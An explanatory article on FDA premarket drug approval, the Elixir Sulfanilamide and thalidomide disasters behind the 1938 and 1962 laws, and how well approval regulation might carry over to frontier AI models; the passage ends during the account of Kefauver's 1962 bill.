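# Drug disasters, FDA premarket approval and proposals for an FDA for AI

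## What premarket approval is

Premarket approval is a rule that bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. In the United States, the regulator for medicines is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under section 355 of *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approved application for it is in effect. Congress passed the first version of this rule in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people in 1937, and strengthened it in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them abroad. More recently, researchers, companies and politicians have proposed a similar rule for the most capable AI models. How well the idea would carry over to AI depends on the details of how the drug system works, especially what happens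 when a company cannot prove its case.

### Before the first patient

A drug's sponsor is the company that submits it for approval and must supply the evidence. The sponsor starts with laboratory and animal tests to find out whether the compound could seriously harm a person, and at what dose. According to *Step 2*, a page of the FDA's public guide to drug development, these studies are usually small but must follow good laboratory practice, a set of minimum standards for staff, equipment, written plans and reports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an application* (2012), the FDA may reject a drug years later if an essential safety study broke those standards without good reason.

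The sponsor does not have to send the regulator anything until it wants to give the compound to a person. The law against shipping unapproved drugs would stop it from sending pills even to the hospitals that run its trials, so it needs an exemption under the investigational new drug rules. According to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the sponsor submits its animal results, a description of how it makes the drug and keeps batches consistent, and a detailed plan for each proposed trial. It also gives the qualifications of the doctors in charge and commits to informed consent and review by an ethics board.

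Then it waits 30 days. An FDA team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist reads the file. The team can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or stops the trial, if for instance the volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the file contains too little information to judge the risk. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*. If the 30 days pass without one, the trial may begin without the FDA's explicit permission, but selling the drug always requires that permission.

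The government is now trying to shorten this period. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) proposed a pilot in which sponsors work with research institutions and submit the file piece by piece. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reported its formal launch on 15 September. The FDA has also clarified which manufacturing data a first human trial requires, because some companies were submitting more than they had to. It expects the clarification to save them 6 to 12 months.

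### Three phases of trials

Trials on people normally run in three phases, each larger than the one before. The FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Further safety data, early signs of benefit | About 33% |
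| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, less common side effects | 25 to 30% |

Multiplied together, the shares imply that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 make it through all three phases. The rest fail while a limited number of closely watched people are taking them.

A phase 3 trial has to separate the effect of the drug from everything else that might make patients look better. The Code of Federal Regulations lists spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. So the sponsor typically gives the drug to one group of patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to another. The trial is judged by an endpoint, which is an outcome such as survival after two years. The endpoint is fixed in advance because a sponsor free to choose it afterwards could search the data for whatever happened to improve.

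The statute allows the sponsor to agree with the FDA in writing on the design and size of a trial. Once testing has begun, the agreement can change only with the sponsor's written consent, or if the responsible FDA director identifies a substantial scientific issue that bears on whether the drug is safe or works. The sponsor must tell the agency about serious side effects during the trial and submit a report afterwards.

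### The application and the burden of proof

If the results are good enough, the sponsor files a new drug application to ask the FDA for permission to sell the drug. The application contains reports of all the studies, from animal tests to phase 3 trials, with the data and analyses, the drug's full composition, the manufacturing methods and a proposed label. The sponsor must include more than the favourable studies, and the FDA may refuse an application that leaves out one of the sponsor's own investigations without explaining the omission.

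The agency can send back an incomplete file. If the file is complete, the review takes 6 to 10 months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Each specialist on the review team reviews one part, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, manipulated or withheld data. For difficult cases, the agency may convene a committee of outside experts, which meets in public. The team then makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides.

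The sponsor bears the burden of proof throughout. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must refuse a drug if the tests show that it is unsafe, but also if they "do not show that such drug is safe", if the agency has too little information to tell, or if there is no substantial evidence that the drug will do what its label claims. A drug that nobody has proved either safe or unsafe therefore stays off the market, whereas a company may sell most other goods until somebody shows a reason to stop it. The statute has the agency weigh benefits against risks when it judges safety, so a cancer drug can be approved with side effects that would keep a headache pill off the market.

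After an unfavourable review, the FDA often asks the sponsor to answer questions from existing data or run new studies, and the sponsor decides whether to continue. The sponsor can also demand a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court, but the court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

The amount of proof a drug needs is less settled than the statute's wording suggests. The statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works, and the FDA long expected two such trials by default. A common statistical threshold for one trial is a one-sided significance level of 0.025. A useless drug would meet that threshold by chance at most once in 40 trials, and would meet it in both of two independent trials at most once in 1,600 attempts.

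In June 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance that makes one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Confirmatory evidence could be trials of the drug in a related disease, results from similar drugs, or records of how the disease progresses without treatment. The statute already allowed approval on this basis and has not changed. The agency also warns in the draft that the usual standard of evidence may be too low for drugs that are unlikely to work, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates work and that trials detect 90% of those. Then 45 effective drugs pass, but so do about 24 of the 950 ineffective ones, so about a third of the drugs that pass don't work.

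In *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, the FDA justifies the change by arguing that biology is better understood and good data are easier to get. Practice had already changed. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) catalogued the studies linked to every novel drug approved from 2016 through 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number per approval was one. Kaplan thinks this may speed up the process but is also a reason to worry about the strength of the evidence.

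### The label and the years after approval

Before sales begin, the FDA and the sponsor agree on the label, the prescribing information that tells doctors what the drug is for and how to use it. The statute requires the FDA to judge safety and effectiveness under the conditions of use in the label, so the agency approves a drug for a particular purpose rather than for use in general.

The FDA also does not treat the finding as final. Its *Step 5* says that it is impossible to have complete information about a drug's safety at the time of approval. Trials are too small to reliably detect rare side effects. Even if all 3,000 people in a large phase 3 trial took the drug, a side effect that affects one person in 10,000 would fail to appear about three times in four. The FDA therefore relies on post-market surveillance, the collection and study of harm reports after a product is on sale. Manufacturers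 must report adverse events to the agency, meaning harmful occurrences after use of the drug, whether or not the drug caused them. Patients and doctors can file reports too. Inspectors also visit factories unannounced, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*.

In response, the FDA can add warnings or, after a hearing, withdraw approval. One ground for withdrawal is new evidence that the drug "is not shown to be safe", so the sponsor is never fully free of the burden of proving safety, although the agency now needs new evidence to act. If the danger to public health is imminent, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

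### Approval regulation and its alternatives

In *An FDA for AI?*, Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call the core of this system approval regulation. Under their definition, a regulator requires a firm to test before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. US drug law combines compulsory testing with a veto based on the results at two points, before human trials and before sale.

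Without the FDA's veto, premarket approval would be only a testing rule. The FDA already applies such a rule to drugs on the market when it requires further studies while sales continue. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of the follow-up studies that sponsors owed on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, sponsors had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments. Some of the other studies may have needed more time, but it is hard to imagine a sponsor leaving so much of phase 3 unfinished, since it could not sell the drug without approval.

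A disclosure rule only requires a firm to report what it knows. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers of certain powerful AI models to give the government test results, but it gave officials no power to block a release based on those results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Registration puts an activity on record. The FDA's *Information for Sponsor-Investigators Submitting Investigational New Drug Applications (INDs)* describes a 2007 law that requires sponsors to enter many of their trials in the public database ClinicalTrials.gov and report the results. Kaplan found that results took longer to appear, on average, than the one year the law allows.

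Liability applies after harm has occurred. A patient who believes a drug caused an injury can sue its maker for compensation, but the patient generally has to prove the case. All of these rules apply to drugs alongside the approval system, and a government could combine them for AI as well.

The veto also affects firms long before any decision. Without it, a firm would usually launch on less evidence than the regulator wants, so the prospect of refusal makes it test more and in the way the regulator prescribes. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a rich company has a reason to stay on good terms with an agency it will soon face again. They also say the system's main cost is the experiments that come before the agency's decision, rather than the decision itself.

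### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. The developer trains the network in a large data centre over weeks or months to predict the next fragment of text, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and can work through problems in many steps. The developer then runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. These include red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. To release the model, the developer may offer access over the internet and keep the weights private, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer may keep updating the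 model after release. Other companies may fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes, or build it into software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

Training an AI model roughly corresponds to discovering a drug in the laboratory, and evaluations correspond to trials. The analogy is weakest after release. A pill reaches the patient with its composition unchanged, and a manufacturer that changed the formula would have to justify it as a new product. Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning and added software can change what a model does and how dangerous it is, which leaves a regulator unsure when an approved model has become a different product.

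They conclude that approval rests on conditions that AI may not meet, not that it is impossible for AI. A drug's sponsor proposes a defined use, and the FDA judges the drug for that use. The drug's trial has an endpoint that both the sponsor and the FDA can measure. The harms are mostly ones that doctors know how to recognise and count, such as liver damage, which researchers have studied for decades. A frontier model has no single use, nobody has settled which test result would show that it is safe enough, and some of the harms people fear most have never happened. AI may therefore lack all three things on which the FDA bases its decision, and anyone who proposes an FDA for AI has to explain what would replace them.

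## Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 safety law

The first American drug approval rule was a response to a disaster in 1937, when a Tennessee company sold a medicine dissolved in a poison. A few tests on animals would have exposed the danger, but no law required them, and selling the poison was legal.

### What the 1906 law allowed

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 mainly regulated purity and labels. The government could seize adulterated or misbranded goods through a court and prosecute the seller, but only once the goods were in trade. In *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation*, Hoge, counsel for the Proprietary Association of branded-medicine makers, called the Act almost entirely negative in its application to drugs. A manufacturer had to declare alcohol, morphine and a few other listed substances on the label, and otherwise only had to avoid false statements.

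Even false claims were hard to punish. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on false statements covered what a drug was and where it came from, but not what it could cure. Congress responded by banning curative claims that were "false and fraudulent", so the government had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. The maker of Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy made from horsetail weed, was acquitted under this rule.

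The Act had no rule against dangerous drugs. Food with a harmful added ingredient counted as adulterated, but that test does not work for medicines, since many useful ones are poisonous in the wrong dose. According to the law professor Cavers in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the FDA could not stop the sale of a drug, however lethal, as long as the drug had the strength its maker declared and its label was not false.

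### The elixir and the recall

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and had saved President Roosevelt's son. Several companies sold it as tablets and capsules. In June 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical normally used as antifreeze. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013) gives the recipe as 10% sulfanilamide, 72% diethylene glycol and 16% water, with flavourings that included raspberry extract, saccharin and caramel.

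The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and approved it without testing whether it was poisonous. A search of the medical journals would have been enough to reveal the danger, since several had reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. In early September Massengill began sending the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, across the country in 633 shipments.

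Patients took it for sore throats, gonorrhoea and other infections. The victims' kidneys failed, and they were ill and in severe pain for one to three weeks. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association (AMA) that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide product had killed several people. The AMA asked for samples and telegraphed Massengill to ask what the product contained. Its laboratory identified diethylene glycol as the poison, and the AMA warned the public through newspapers and radio. Animal experiments in Chicago confirmed that this solvent, not the sulfanilamide, was to blame. One of the researchers was a graduate student, Frances Kelsey, who later used the 1938 law to keep thalidomide off the American market (Gaw, 2015, *Drugs that will take little lives*).

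A doctor in New York told the FDA of the deaths three days after the AMA had heard of them. When FDA inspectors reached Massengill's headquarters, they found that the company already knew the elixir was poisonous. It had sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking for the product back, but had not mentioned that it could kill. At the FDA's insistence, the company sent a second round of telegrams warning that the elixir "may be dangerous to life".

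The FDA then put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, with help from state and local officials. They followed the company's shipping records to wholesalers and drugstores, and then to individual patients. In one establishment they checked 20,000 sales slips. They also had to find Massengill's 200 salesmen. One in Texas gave them the information only after state authorities jailed him. Some druggists had sold the elixir without a prescription to people whose names they didn't know, and one prescription identified the patient only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". A South Carolina doctor told an inspector that none of his five patients had died, but four had. The inspector heard local talk about a mill worker's death and found the bottle, with the doctor's label on it, on the man's grave.

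Searchers recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. Patients had drunk the rest, a little under 6 gallons. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (Junod, 2018) cites an estimate that the full amount could have killed more than 4,000 people. The figure is roughly what it would be if the recovered elixir had killed as many people per gallon as the elixir that patients drank.

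Most accounts put the number of deaths at 105 or 107. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, counts 105, while Junod and Gaw give 107. The difference probably comes from doubtful cases, since some of the patients were already seriously ill. US Deadly Events' *1937 — Sep-Oct, Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning due to addition of diethylene glycol* lists the deaths by state, marks several as only possible or probable, and gives a range for some states, such as seven to nine for Texas. Cavers, who wrote soon after the Act passed, estimated that at least 73 people and perhaps more than 90 had died. Akst counts 71 adults and 34 children among the dead, although some accounts say that most of the victims were children. Time's *Medicine*, published when the toll stood at 41, reported that most victims had been suffering from gonorrhoea.

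The FDA could seize the elixir only because of its name. The word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none, so the label was false. The government made 25 seizures on a charge of misbranding. According to Ballentine, the FDA would have had no legal authority to recover the product if Massengill had called it a "solution". The label also didn't mention diethylene glycol, but this was legal because the solvent was not among the substances the 1906 Act required makers to declare.

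The Massengill company paid a fine of about $26,000, which Junod describes as the largest ever under the 1906 Act. Watkins killed himself. Samuel Massengill, the company's owner, expressed regret but said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." He was right as far as drug safety law went, because his company had no legal duty to find out whether its medicine was poisonous.

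### The bill before the deaths

A bill to replace the 1906 Act was already more than four years old. In early 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, gave Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, permission to draft it. The FDA was then part of the Department of Agriculture. Royal Copeland, a doctor and senator from New York, introduced the bill that June.

The bill did not require premarket approval. Cavers, who helped draft it, explains that the drafters' task was to revise the law within the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after they had happened. He thought a licensing system would greatly improve consumer protection if it were feasible, but that Congress would not have accepted one. He also doubted that anybody could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems.

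The bill would have let the FDA act against any drug that was dangerous when used as its label directed. The agency would not have had to rely on the word "elixir", but the power would have applied only once a drug was on the market. Cavers thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier versions of the bill.

The bill stalled over other matters. Makers of branded medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing the same product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising, did not want to share that job with the FDA. Apple growers, whose fruit carried residues of a lead and arsenic spray, wanted the courts to have more power to overturn the government's limits on poisons in food.

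Even so, the bill came close to passing more than once. The Senate approved a version in 1935 and the House approved another in 1936. That attempt failed when the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have given the FDA control of advertising that affected health. The Senate passed the bill again in March 1937, six months before the first shipments of the elixir, but the House did not act on it that year.

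### What the 1938 Act required

After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs. It barred any drug that experts did not generally recognise as safe unless the company had a notice from the Secretary of Agriculture that the drug was "not unsafe for use". Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a more complete version in the House. With minor changes, Chapman's version became the new-drug section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

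Copeland's bill would have kept a drug off the market until the government acted, whereas the Act let a company sell a drug 60 days after filing an application unless the Secretary refused the application, which required a hearing. The Secretary could extend the period to 180 days if the application needed more study. FDA's *Part II*, part of the agency's official history, says that the Act "mandated pre-market approval of all new drugs", but strictly speaking the Act did not require approval, since a company could sell its drug if the agency did nothing. The 30-day wait before human trials still works this way.

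The application was already similar to today's, with reports of the safety tests and details of the drug's composition, manufacture and labels. The company already had to prove that the drug was safe, even though an application took effect automatically if the Secretary did not act in time. The Secretary could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe, if there was too little information to decide, or if the manufacturing methods could not keep the drug's strength, quality and purity consistent. The Secretary could also suspend an application later if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe.

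A drug counted as new if qualified experts did not generally recognise it as safe for the use on its label. Under the first regulations, which Hoge describes, a familiar drug could also count as new if its dose, use or combination changed, or if it had a new solvent. Massengill would therefore have had to file an application for the elixir and disclose the diethylene glycol. Most of the Act came into force a year after Roosevelt signed it, but the new-drug section took effect immediately.

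None of the grounds for refusal concerned whether the drug worked. The Act dealt with useless drugs through their labels, which could not be "false or misleading". The government no longer had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, but it still had to challenge the false claim after the drug went on sale.

In practice, safety was hard to separate from benefit. Hoge argued that safety is relative, using sulfanilamide itself as his example. The drug had toxic effects in some patients, and a critic who looked only at those might condemn it, even though it cured forms of meningitis that had previously been fatal. An official judging the safety of such a drug needed some idea of how much good it did, but the Act did not require the company to prove that it was effective.

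Hoge also objected that the Act relied on the current opinion of experts, who had often been wrong, and that the courts had little power to overturn the Secretary's findings of fact. He feared that a mistaken refusal could destroy a useful drug and discourage others. But he agreed that no drug should go on sale until its maker had tested it by all known and appropriate methods.

### Did the deaths cause the law?

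Carpenter and Sin (2007) observe in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars commonly trace new regulatory laws to crises, tragedies or scandals. In what they call the tragedy narrative, a dramatic event shows what can go wrong in an unregulated market, the public is outraged, and politicians respond with a law. This narrative is an alternative to capture theory, which holds that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates.

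The 1938 Act is a standard example, but only one part of it clearly fits. Most of the drug provisions were in the bill before anyone had heard of the elixir:

| Matter | 1906 Act | Bill before the deaths | 1938 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that are dangerous when used as labelled | No rule | FDA can act once they are on sale | Same as the bill |
| False claims of a cure on labels | Government must prove intent to deceive | No proof of intent needed | Same as the bill |
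| New drugs | No rule | No special rule | Application and 60-day wait |
| Drug advertising | FTC | FDA, in the Senate's version | FTC, under a separate law |

The deaths are almost certainly why the law included a new-drug section. Cavers says the tragedy was directly responsible for it, and Hoge, who worked for the other side, agrees. The Senate passed Copeland's version without debate. Cavers had concluded from the bill's long struggle that Congress would not have accepted a general licensing system, but after the deaths Congress accepted something close to one for new drugs. Wax sees this as the point when the FDA began to change from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new ones.

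The disaster's effect on the rest of the bill is less clear. Junod credits the horror of the deaths with pushing the bill through Congress and wonders whether it could have passed without public support. Cavers, who is more cautious, writes that during the five years there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass, and that the main dispute was over how much it would protect consumers.

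That fight continued after the deaths. In January 1938 the House voted to strengthen the FTC's control over food and drug advertising, and the Senate agreed in March, which ended the FDA's hopes of gaining that control. The bill's supporters lost on this point, but the votes probably made the bill easier to pass by settling the dispute that had defeated the 1936 version.

The apple growers then won a clause in the House bill under which a single district court could block a regulation throughout the country. The Secretary of Agriculture said that it would be better to keep the 1906 Act than to accept this clause. The House passed the bill with the clause anyway, on 1 June 1938. Negotiators from the two chambers weakened the clause, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June. The bill's supporters came close to losing it over this dispute, which suggests that the deaths had not made its passage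 inevitable.

The public also seems to have played a smaller part in passing the Act than the tragedy narrative implies. People heard about the deaths but paid little attention to the bill. The mother of a six-year-old girl who had died wrote to Roosevelt, and according to Gaw the Secretary of Agriculture put her letter and the child's photograph in his report on the disaster. But Cavers found that the New York Times had mentioned the bill on its front page only once in five years, in 1935, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, he suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew about it.

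Much of the pressure for a new law came from people who had wanted one long before the elixir. Cavers praises the national women's organisations for their persistence. Campbell used the disaster to argue that the FDA should not have to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding" to remove a poison from the market. Without them, Congress might well have investigated the deaths and done nothing more.

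Campbell pointed out in the same statement that earlier harms had produced no law. Dinitrophenol, a weight-loss drug, had killed and blinded people for several years and was still doing so. Cinchophen, a remedy for rheumatism, had caused deaths from liver damage. The FDA had put on an exhibition of harmful or worthless products that were legal under the 1906 Act, including a radium tonic that killed its users slowly and an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman. A reporter called it the American Chamber of Horrors. The exhibition attracted attention and helped win over women's groups, but the bill still did not pass.

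The elixir differed from these products in several ways that may have mattered. It killed about a hundred people within two months, while dinitrophenol did its damage over a longer period. Chemists could name the cause within days of the first reports, and anybody could understand what the company had failed to do. Sulfanilamide was also a drug that doctors prescribed and trusted, rather than a beauty product or a quack tonic. There are too few cases to tell which difference was decisive. A bill was already pending in 1937, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it had also been pending while dinitrophenol was killing people.

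## Thalidomide and the 1962 effectiveness law

In 1960, a company in Cincinnati applied under the 1938 law to sell a sleeping pill called thalidomide. The FDA kept the drug off the American market because the company never proved it was safe. In other countries, it injured thousands of children before they were born. Congress responded in 1962 with a law best known for requiring companies to prove that their drugs are effective as well as safe, although thalidomide was an effective sleeping pill.

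### The drug and the damage

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, can kill in an overdose, but animals survived very large doses of thalidomide. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), the drug was very effective, its sellers advertised it as completely safe, and it reached 46 countries. It also relieved nausea, so doctors gave it to pregnant women with morning sickness. By the late 1950s it was selling almost as well as aspirin, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

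Thalidomide damages an embryo between about the 20th and the 36th day after fertilisation, though the mother might notice only drowsiness. Researchers think exposure outside this period does no such harm. The best-known injury is phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing, so that a hand may grow almost directly from the shoulder. The drug also damaged eyes, ears, hearts, kidneys and other organs, and as many as 40% of the severely affected babies died.

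Vargesson puts the number of affected children at over 10,000, which matches an FDA estimate. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann gives 8,000 to 10,000, plus an unknown number of stillbirths. Nobody will ever know the true figure, because many affected pregnancies probably ended in miscarriage and nobody recorded how many women took the drug.

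In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia independently traced the birth defects to thalidomide, and by 1962 the drug was gone from most markets. It has since returned as a treatment for complications of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. When the FDA allowed its sale in 1998, it required patients who could become pregnant to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception.

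### Kelsey's review

The William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide under the brand name Kevadon. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, who had worked on Elixir Sulfanilamide as a graduate student. She was a doctor and pharmacologist and had joined the agency a month earlier. In her *Autobiographical Reflections*, which the FDA published, she recalls that her supervisors chose an easy case for a newcomer and expected no problems with a sleeping pill.

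Under the 1938 Act, Merrell could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA stopped it. The agency could hold a drug back without formally refusing it by declaring the application incomplete and listing what was missing. The 60 days started again when the company sent more material. Staff had to send a letter before each 60-day period ended, and they got a reminder on the 59th day. Kelsey had heard that the agency once missed a deadline and the drug was approved automatically.

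All three people who reviewed the file found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and discovered mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals might have survived large doses because they had absorbed so little of the drug. Kelsey reviewed the evidence from patients, about thirty doctors' reports, and thought most were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. Her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, described one section as "an interesting collection of meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Kelsey suspected that Merrell had been careless because the drug was already a success in Europe and approval looked certain.

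Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor named Leslie Florence. He reported that patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time had developed peripheral neuritis, nerve damage that causes painful tingling in the hands and feet. This was a strange side effect for a sleeping pill. Doctors and companies in Europe already knew about the problem, but the FDA did not. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, said he had learned of it from the same letter, although he had not mentioned it to her in several phone calls.

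Murray went to Europe and reported that the nerve damage was not very serious and might come from a poor diet. Kelsey was not persuaded. She had Merrell question its American investigators, which turned up several more cases. On 25 May she wrote to Murray that the company had apparently known of the damage and had not openly disclosed it, and he thought the letter slightly libellous.

The nerve damage led her to ask whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult, it might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. She knew from her wartime research that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine, although adult rabbits did so quickly. Doctors had also recently found that certain hormones, given to prevent miscarriage, had masculinised some baby girls. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy and was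 unwilling to do more studies, but it offered to put a warning on the label.

The company kept phoning, as often as three times a week, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*, and appealed to Kelsey's superiors, who supported her. It argued that people could not kill themselves with thalidomide as they could with barbiturates. Kelsey saw some truth in this but did not think it outweighed what was still unknown about the drug. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) reproduces her memo of 26 September 1961, in which she told Murray that she was "concerned about the use of the drug in pregnancy". Murray wanted a decision in October so that Merrell could start selling the drug by Christmas, its best season for sedatives.

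Kelsey did not know about the birth defects in Europe and had not anticipated missing limbs. She was very surprised when Murray told the FDA on 30 November that the German company was withdrawing the drug. She recalls that her objections were largely theoretical and rested on the lack of evidence that thalidomide was safe. That was enough under the 1938 Act, because the burden of proof was on Merrell. Merrell stopped its trials and withdrew the application on 8 March 1962.

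The FDA might not have held out indefinitely. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, an attack on the FDA's modern powers, argue that it would probably have approved the drug eventually. This is plausible, since Merrell had agreed to warn about both nerve damage and pregnancy, and Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who studied the affected children in Germany, was convinced that the US system would have let thalidomide through.

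Hooper and Henderson also repeat a story that Kelsey caused the delay by losing some of Merrell's papers. Their source is a man who says he worked with her at the drug company Lederle after her career at the FDA. But according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she held a teaching fellowship funded by Lederle before she joined the FDA, where she stayed until she was 90. The story also doesn't explain why her two colleagues found the application deficient. Hooper and Henderson are right, though, that the proof of harm came from patients in other countries. Kelsey's demand for evidence kept the drug off the market for the 14 months it took that proof to arrive.

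### The tablets already in the country

Thalidomide reached American patients anyway. The 1938 Act exempted drugs under investigation, and a company could hand these out freely to qualified investigators as long as it labelled them investigational, according to *Orphans in the Market*. The FDA could have written stricter rules, but it did not use this power to regulate trials until 1961, according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*.

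Merrell had given the FDA a list of thirty or forty investigators, but in the spring of 1962 the agency learned that the company had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors. They had received over 2.5 million tablets and given them to about 20,000 patients. Merrell's sales staff were told to present the drug as almost approved, and doctors were told that they need not bother much about keeping records. The distribution was more like an advance sales campaign than a trial. Many of the patients and some of the doctors did not know that the drug was experimental.

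The warnings were slow as a result. On 5 December 1961 Merrell wrote to the investigators it had named in its application, and the FDA assumed that these were all the doctors who had the drug. The company did not write to the others until February or March. On 11 April the FDA asked for a complete list, and its inspectors then visited the doctors one by one to collect leftover tablets and ask about pregnant patients.

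Confusion about the drug's status in the United States may also have obscured a clue to its dangers. A German researcher, H. Weicker, had written to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen more of these deformities. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any. Weicker discounted those cases because he believed thalidomide was on general sale in America, which should have led to defects across the country.

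The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States. Kelsey and Swann both attribute about ten to the drug distributed for trials and seven to thalidomide that the parents had obtained abroad. US Thalidomide Survivors gives nine and eight on its website. Estimates of how many pregnant women took the American tablets vary much more. *US Regulatory Response* gives at least 207, Swann more than 600, and Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* thousands.

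The count of 17 is best read as a minimum. Kelsey did not claim it was complete, since doctors had handed the drug out casually and some parents did not want to talk about what had happened, but she thought there were probably not many more cases. US Thalidomide Survivors (2023) disagrees, estimating that 100 to 200 survivors live in the United States. Phocomelia has other causes, though, and no official body has assessed these people. The group is asking Congress to set up an expert panel to do so, modelled on a Canadian programme. It also reports that the FDA wanted Merrell prosecuted but the Justice Department declined, on the grounds that there was only one victim of the American tablets.

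### Kefauver's bill

The 1962 law grew out of an investigation of drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the pharmaceutical industry in 1959. Witnesses described enormous markups. Then a former drug company executive, complaining about misleading advertising, added that some of the products did not work. According to Swann, the remark surprised people and attracted a great deal of attention. The hearings also covered deceptive advertisements. Swann gives the example of a nitroglycerin product whose maker cited a favourable medical article about a different form of the drug.

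Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 to shorten drug patents, curb marketing, lower prices and make companies prove that their drugs worked. The industry fought the bill, and so did the American Medical Association and many medical researchers, who objected to giving the FDA more control over drug studies. The Kennedy administration did not support it at first. Most of the provisions on price competition were removed before the bill passed, and Kefauver later said that the bill had been losing momentum by the summer of 1962.

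The news from Germany did not revive Kefauver's bill. Taussig described the deformed children to a House committee in the spring of 1962, and a few press reports followed, but coverage soon stopped. Kefauver's staff then gave the story of Kelsey's review to the Washington Post. The Post ran it on the front page on 15 July, more than seven months after thalidomide had come off the German market, and the rest of the press took it up. In August President Kennedy warned Americans that they might still have the drug in their medicine cabinets. He also gave Kelsey a medal for distinguished federal service. Kefauver's staff had nominated her for it after the list of that year's winners was out.

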